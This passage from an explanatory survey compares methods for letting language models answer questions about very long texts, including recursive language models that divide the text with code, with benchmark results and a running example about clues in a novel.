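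Unlike bounded notes, the tree doesn't force the system to discard clue A, because the scene's original text stays in the search index. The model still has to find the clue, and the tree helps only if a storyline leads to that scene. On NovelQA's questions that need several pieces of evidence, the tree scored 30.5%, and a system that divides the text among several model calls scored 30.7%. On questions that need one piece, the tree scored 66.3% and the other system 57.1%. The tree was 4.4 points behind on questions about relationships between characters, whose answers may depend on a single remark in one scene. Building the tree takes a model call for every chapter and several more for the storylines, so it makes sense mainly for a book that people will ask many questions about.

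## Dividing the text among many model calls

A single model that reads a book with a running memory has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter. Another approach gives each short piece of the book to a separate model call and then combines the answers, so that no call reads much. As *Trained Agentic Context Management* recounts, OpenAI did this in 2021 with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens. The model summarized sections of books and then summarized the summaries. In newer systems, the model decides how to divide the text.

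### A model that writes its own reading program

*Recursive Language Models* introduced the best-known design of this kind in December 2025. It works as follows:

1. A program stores the whole text as a variable in a Python environment and adds a function that sends a prompt to another model call.
2. The top-level model, or root, receives the question, the length of the text, a short extract and instructions for using the environment. It doesn't receive the text itself.
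3. The root writes code, for example to print a few lines, search for a word or split the text into chapters.
4. The environment runs the code and shows the root only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
5. The code can also call the model on one piece after another inside a loop and store the answers in new variables.
6. The root repeats steps 3 to 5 until its code stores a final answer.

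For the lodger novel, the root might write:

    notes = []
    for chapter in chapters:
        notes.append(ask_model(question + chapter))
    answer = ask_model(question + str(notes))

The root's window then holds only its own code and brief output. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a window of 272,000 tokens has room for 136 turns, and each turn can start any number of calls.

Recursion depth is the number of levels of calls below the root. At depth zero, the root can run code but can't call a model. At depth one, it can call ordinary models, which each read a piece of the text and answer. From depth two on, the calls get their own environments and can divide their pieces again.

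In one run on the all-pairs variant of OOLONG, the input listed nearly 800 short questions with the numbers of the users who had asked them. The task was to name every pair of users who had both asked a question of certain types. The root model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, sent the questions in batches of 100 to separate calls, which labeled them by type. Ordinary code then found the 131 users who qualified and listed their 8,515 pairs. A model reading the text directly would have had to write out all those pairs itself. The run was wasteful, though, because the root model built its answer early, then discarded it and made more calls.

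A more common way to handle long inputs is for the agent to read until its context window is full, replace what it has read with a summary and continue. This loses details for the same reason a running memory does, whereas a recursive language model keeps the original text in a variable and can reread it.

When an agent receives the whole text in its prompt, the text has to fit in the context window along with all the agent's work. The agent may be able to call other models, but it has to write out each request. Checking 1,600 passages this way would take 1,600 requests, while a loop in code would take a few lines.

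### What GPT-5 gained

*Recursive Language Models* compares several ways of using GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens. In the recursive versions, GPT-5 was the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls. The code questions are multiple-choice questions about whole software projects. Answering each document question requires information from several of 1,000 documents. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

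| Method | Code questions (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Document questions (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | All pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Summarizing agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
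| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 scored zero on the document questions because the inputs didn't fit in its window, and neither did some of the software projects. The first two columns therefore mostly measure the benefit of keeping the text outside the window. OpenCode, a coding agent, got the same benefit without recursive calls in its code. It scored 18.0 on the code questions with the text in its prompt and 64.0 with the text in a file. With the file, it beat every recursive version on the document questions, though by as little as two points, and beat depth one on the code questions by one question out of 50.

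The OOLONG text fits easily in GPT-5's window, so the comparison there is more informative about reading. The root model scored lower with code alone than GPT-5 did reading the text directly, probably because keyword rules are bad at sorting questions by meaning. Adding model calls raised the score from 36.0 to 56.0. But on the all-pairs task, most of the gain came from code, which scored 43.9 without model calls.

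The summarizing agent matched depth zero on the code questions but cost about seven times as much. It had the handicap of using the cheaper GPT-5-nano for its summaries, although GPT-5's own summaries did about equally well in a trial on 20 document questions. Costs varied widely between runs. On OOLONG, the depth-one system averaged $0.43, with a standard deviation of $0.85. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct one, but a few runs where an answer was hard to find raised the average.

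Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, repeated three of these tests at Apple and doubted that recursion is the main source of the gains. With GPT-5, removing the model calls raised the score from 59.5 to 65.2 on the code questions and from 86.0 to 89.7 on the document questions, and lowered it only on OOLONG, from 53.0 to 50.5. With Qwen3-Coder, the calls raised the score on all three tests, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. GPT-5 without calls scored 36.0 on OOLONG in the original paper and 50.5 in the repetition, so a gap of a few points on 50 questions means little.

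Alizadeh and colleagues got better results by running eight programs for each question. Their system keeps the programs that reached the most common answer, then prefers those with short reasoning and high stated confidence. This raised GPT-5's score without calls to 60.7 on OOLONG. The eight programs ran in parallel, so the comparison with a single recursive run roughly matches time but not computation.

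They also found that recursion often lowered scores on texts under 131,000 tokens, which the model could read directly. It helped more with code and structured data than with long documents and conversations. Novels are more like the latter, where keywords and regular formatting are less reliable guides to what matters.

### Why deeper recursion helps in one paper and hurts in another

In March 2026, *Think, But Don't Overthink* tested the design with two other models, on 20 questions per condition. The next table gives the scores on a needle test and on OOLONG.

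| Model and test | Direct reading | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, needle | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Kimi K2, needle | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Recursion hurt on the needle test, which both models could already do perfectly. It also slowed DeepSeek from 3.6 seconds per needle question with direct reading to 89 seconds at depth one and 345 seconds at depth two. In one depth-two run, DeepSeek had to find invented "magic numbers" in the text but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which must have come from its training.

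DeepSeek's rise from 0.0 to 42.1 on OOLONG is poor evidence that recursion improves reading, though the paper presents it as a success for depth one. According to the paper's appendix, DeepSeek had found the answers when reading directly but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Kimi K2, which did follow the format, scored 26.6 points lower at depth one.

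These results conflict with the original less than they seem to. In the original, deeper recursion raised GPT-5's OOLONG score only from 56.0 at depth one to 58.0 at depth three. The clear gain was on the all-pairs task, from 58.0 to 76.0, and the reproduction didn't include that task. The reproduction's OOLONG texts were also shorter, at most 65,536 tokens, so the models had less to gain from dividing them.

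The model's coding skill probably matters too. In the original paper, which attributes the drop to frequent syntax errors, Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 to 26.0 on OOLONG between depth one and depth two. More levels mean more programs that can fail. If each program has a 10% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a run that depends on ten programs succeeds only about 35% of the time. In the reproduction, Kimi K2 made a related mistake, returning lines of Python as its answer. Twenty questions, run once each, are too few to settle differences of five points.

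*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion with a fixed number of levels adds no power beyond that of a single model that summarizes its own window. For example, with three levels of calls below the root, at most four windows are in use along any one branch, and one window four times as large could do the same work. If the depth can grow with the problem, recursion makes possible some long computations that would otherwise need an exponentially larger window. The theorem assumes that each window is at least as long as the input, so it supports deep recursion for long computations more than for reading texts that don't fit. Recursive language models also store results in variables outside every window, which may change the comparison with a single model.

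### Newer models, and training them to delegate

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab returned to these questions in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), testing two newer Alibaba models, Qwen3-30B and the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, on eight sets of long tasks. The table gives the average score over all eight and the scores on three of them. The game transcripts are the *Critical Role* episodes from OOLONG-real, here about 175,000 tokens long.

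| Model and method | Game transcripts | CorpusQA | LooGLE v2, over 500,000 tokens | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 18.7 | 11.7 | 34.5 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, recursive | 15.1 | 11.2 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct | 20.7 | 28.2 | 44.1 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, code but no calls | 20.6 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, recursive | 33.3 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, recursive and trained for it | 43.2 | 61.6 | 82.0 | 58.5 |

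Recursion hurt the weaker model and helped the stronger one. On the transcripts, the most story-like of these texts, code alone scored no higher than direct reading, so the gain came from the model calls.

For the last row, Zhang and colleagues trained the root on about 8,000 example runs of invented tasks, which Claude Opus 5.5 designed after seeing a separate set of questions from each benchmark. The texts were new, but the methods for solving the tasks were meant to carry over, so part of the gain comes from training for these kinds of question.

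In another experiment, they trained the recursive system on short texts and tested it on texts 2 to 64 times as long. Its scores on the long texts stayed close to those on the short ones. The model that read each text directly got better at short texts but generalized poorly to longer ones. The recursive system splits a longer text into more pieces, but each call still gets a piece of a familiar size, which avoids much of the trouble attention has with unfamiliar lengths.

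Zhang and colleagues also tested deeper recursion, using chains of four tasks in which solving one task revealed the next. The trained model solved 97.5% of these tasks when it did them separately, which would give 90% for all four if earlier work didn't interfere. When it worked through the whole chain in one root call, it completed 55.2% of chains. Prompting it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh recursive call lowered this to 47.2%, but training it on examples of that handover raised it to 77.5%. This supports the view that models have to learn to use deeper recursion.

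*Trained Agentic Context Management* found the same for a simpler system with only two tools, one to read a stretch of text and one to start another copy of the model. Without training, GPT-5.4 and others sometimes passed the original question to a copy unchanged, and Claude Opus 4.6 spent $300 on a 100-question test by building huge trees of calls, yet still overcounted. After training, a Qwen model whose copies could each hold 8,000 tokens scored 56.1% on OOLONG-synth at 80,000 tokens, against 53.9% for GPT-5.4 reading everything. The Qwen model trailed at 160,000 tokens, 46.4% to 55.6%, and the two were within a point at 320,000. With only 30 questions at each length, these scores are best read as roughly equal, which is notable for a model with an 8,000-token window.

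### Tasks that split cleanly

A task divides well if each reader can write a short report from its own piece and the reports together determine the answer. Counting is the simplest case, since the counts add up. For an average, each reader has to report a sum and a count, because averaging the averages gives the wrong result when the pieces differ in size. Finding the second-smallest number in a list requires each reader to report its two smallest.

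Deciding what each reader should report is harder when the question has several parts. One training question in *Trained Agentic Context Management* asks how many sections contain more sentences with a proper noun than without. A section may span two pieces, so a reader can't always tell which kind is more common. Each reader therefore has to return both counts for every section it sees, and the model that divides the work has to plan for this before the reading starts. Items can also be split at a boundary, so each reader in this system is responsible for every item that starts in its piece and reads on until the last one is complete.

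Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses into three factors:

Share of the ideal score kept = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

ρ_task is the share of the ideal score still possible if every report is as good as its format allows. ρ_agg is the share of that score kept when the reports are combined, and ρ_model is the share left after the readers' own errors. With values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the system keeps 77% of the ideal score. If the task doesn't divide well, ρ_task is low, and better readers can't raise the result above it. Xu and colleagues call this the silo effect.

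They also prove that, beyond some length, dividing the text scores higher than giving it all to one model if the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with length and each piece adds at most a fixed loss. Loss here is −ln of the share of the score kept. Dividing can still do badly when there are many pieces. If each piece adds a loss of 0.01, dividing into 21 chapters keeps 81% of the score, but dividing into 300 pieces keeps only 5%.

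In their tests on models from 2024, weak models reading the text in pieces often beat GPT-4o reading all of it at once. The premise may fit newer models less well. On OOLONG-synth, GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.8% to 47.9% as the text grew 32-fold, so its loss (the negative log of the score) only a little more than doubled, from 0.33 to 0.74. Dividing the text has less advantage over a single model like that, at least until the text no longer fits in its context window.

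### Who asks the second question?

Suppose the lodger novel has 21 chapters of equal length, with clue A (the name Vale) in chapter 2, clue B (whose name it is) in chapter 10 and clue C (the theft) in chapter 20. A root model call sends each chapter to a separate reader with the question "Who took the case?"

The reader of chapter 20 reports clue C. The reader of chapter 2 sees a man harmlessly signing a guest book and reports nothing. The reader of chapter 10 also has no reason to mention an assumed name. If the root combines these reports, it answers "the lodger from room 7". Smarter readers wouldn't help, because nothing in chapter 2 or chapter 10 connects either chapter to the theft.

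The root has to detect that the answer is incomplete and query all the readers for the identity of the lodger in room 7. After the reply "Vale", it has to query them again for the person who uses that name. This takes three rounds of 21 calls, one round for each level of reasoning depth, but a recursion depth of one is enough. The three rounds read 450,000 tokens in total, but because each call is short, they need only about 3.2 billion comparisons per attention head, against 22.5 billion for one pass over the novel. The root could avoid most of this computation by searching for "room 7" and "Vale" with code, as in repeated search. Rereading the full text is useful when the clue uses other words.

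Keeping a list of what is still unknown should make the second question more likely. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing findings as a graph of claims, partial answers and open questions. For the lodger novel, the partial answer "the lodger" would link to the open question "Who is the lodger in room 7?"

Guha and colleagues also propose a stopping rule. If P adds a new piece of evidence to the system's state θ, and Q tidies up that state by merging duplicates and resolving conflicts, the rule looks at

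‖Q(P(θ)) − P(Q(θ))‖

The system stops when the difference between adding first and tidying first, averaged over several steps, is small. But a chapter with nothing relevant leaves the state unchanged, so the difference is zero. After clue C, a run of such chapters could stop the search before it reached clue A. The paper acknowledges that a small difference doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In this example, a safer rule would be to continue while a question is open.

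Mitra and Ulukus (2026), in *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning*, describe a system designed to hand over unfinished work. One root works for a while, then passes a fresh root a summary, its working notes and one concrete next step. It can also leave files, such as a table of candidate events, for later roots to check and correct. Each new root can still consult the original text, so it can look up details missing from the notes. In the lodger novel, the next step after chapter 20 could be to find out who stayed in room 7.

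With GPT-5-mini and an average of 3.4 roots, the chained system scored 38% on OOLONG-real, against 14% for an ordinary run of the same model with tools. It also scored higher on RULER (92% against 87%), on BABILong, which hides simple facts in long texts (59% against 44%), and on LongBench-V2 (52% against 41%). The average cost per question rose from about $0.13 to $0.32. Mitra and Ulukus did not test a recursive language model without chaining, so the gains may come from the code environment, the extra computation or the fresh starts. Their system can also preserve a mistake, because later roots tend to keep the first root's definition of what counts as an event.

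### Stories that change their own past

Asking more questions works in the lodger example because each clue keeps its meaning. In many stories, a later chapter changes the meaning of an earlier one. Suppose Orr lends the lodger a coat in chapter 5. A reader of that chapter alone would call this kindness, but once the book reveals that the lodger is Orr's brother and a thief, the loan may be help with an escape. The root can then send out chapter 5 again with the new fact in the prompt, but it can't identify which chapters the fact affects, so it may have to send out all 21 again after every important revelation.

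Even counting can be hard to divide among model calls. If Orr falsely says in chapter 3 that he is an only child, and the evidence against it is in another chapter, a call that reads only chapter 3 can't identify the lie. Adding up the counts from separate calls therefore works only for lies that are apparent within their own passage.

Irony and changing motives cause similar trouble. If a narrator keeps praising Orr's honesty while the plot shows him cheating, a reader given only a chapter of praise would report that he is honest. If Orr protects his brother first out of loyalty and later out of fear, reports from different chapters can give different motives and both be correct. A combining step that keeps the most common answer would drop one motive, but an answer about his motives should describe the change.

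Reading the pieces in order with a running memory keeps more of the story's context. The instructions given to recursive language models include an example in which the root model reads a Harry Potter book section by section. But errors in one step can carry over into later steps. On RULER's task of tracking variables through a text, the score of the trained system in *Trained Agentic Context Management* fell from 100% at 40,000 tokens to 64% at 320,000.

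There is little evidence about divided reading of actual novels, and there seems to be no published test of recursive language models on a set of whole novels. The closest result is in *Storyline Trees*, where dividing novels among several calls scored almost the same as the tree on questions needing several pieces of evidence. Du and colleagues compared search with full reading but did not test divided reading, so nobody knows whether it would do better than reading the whole book.
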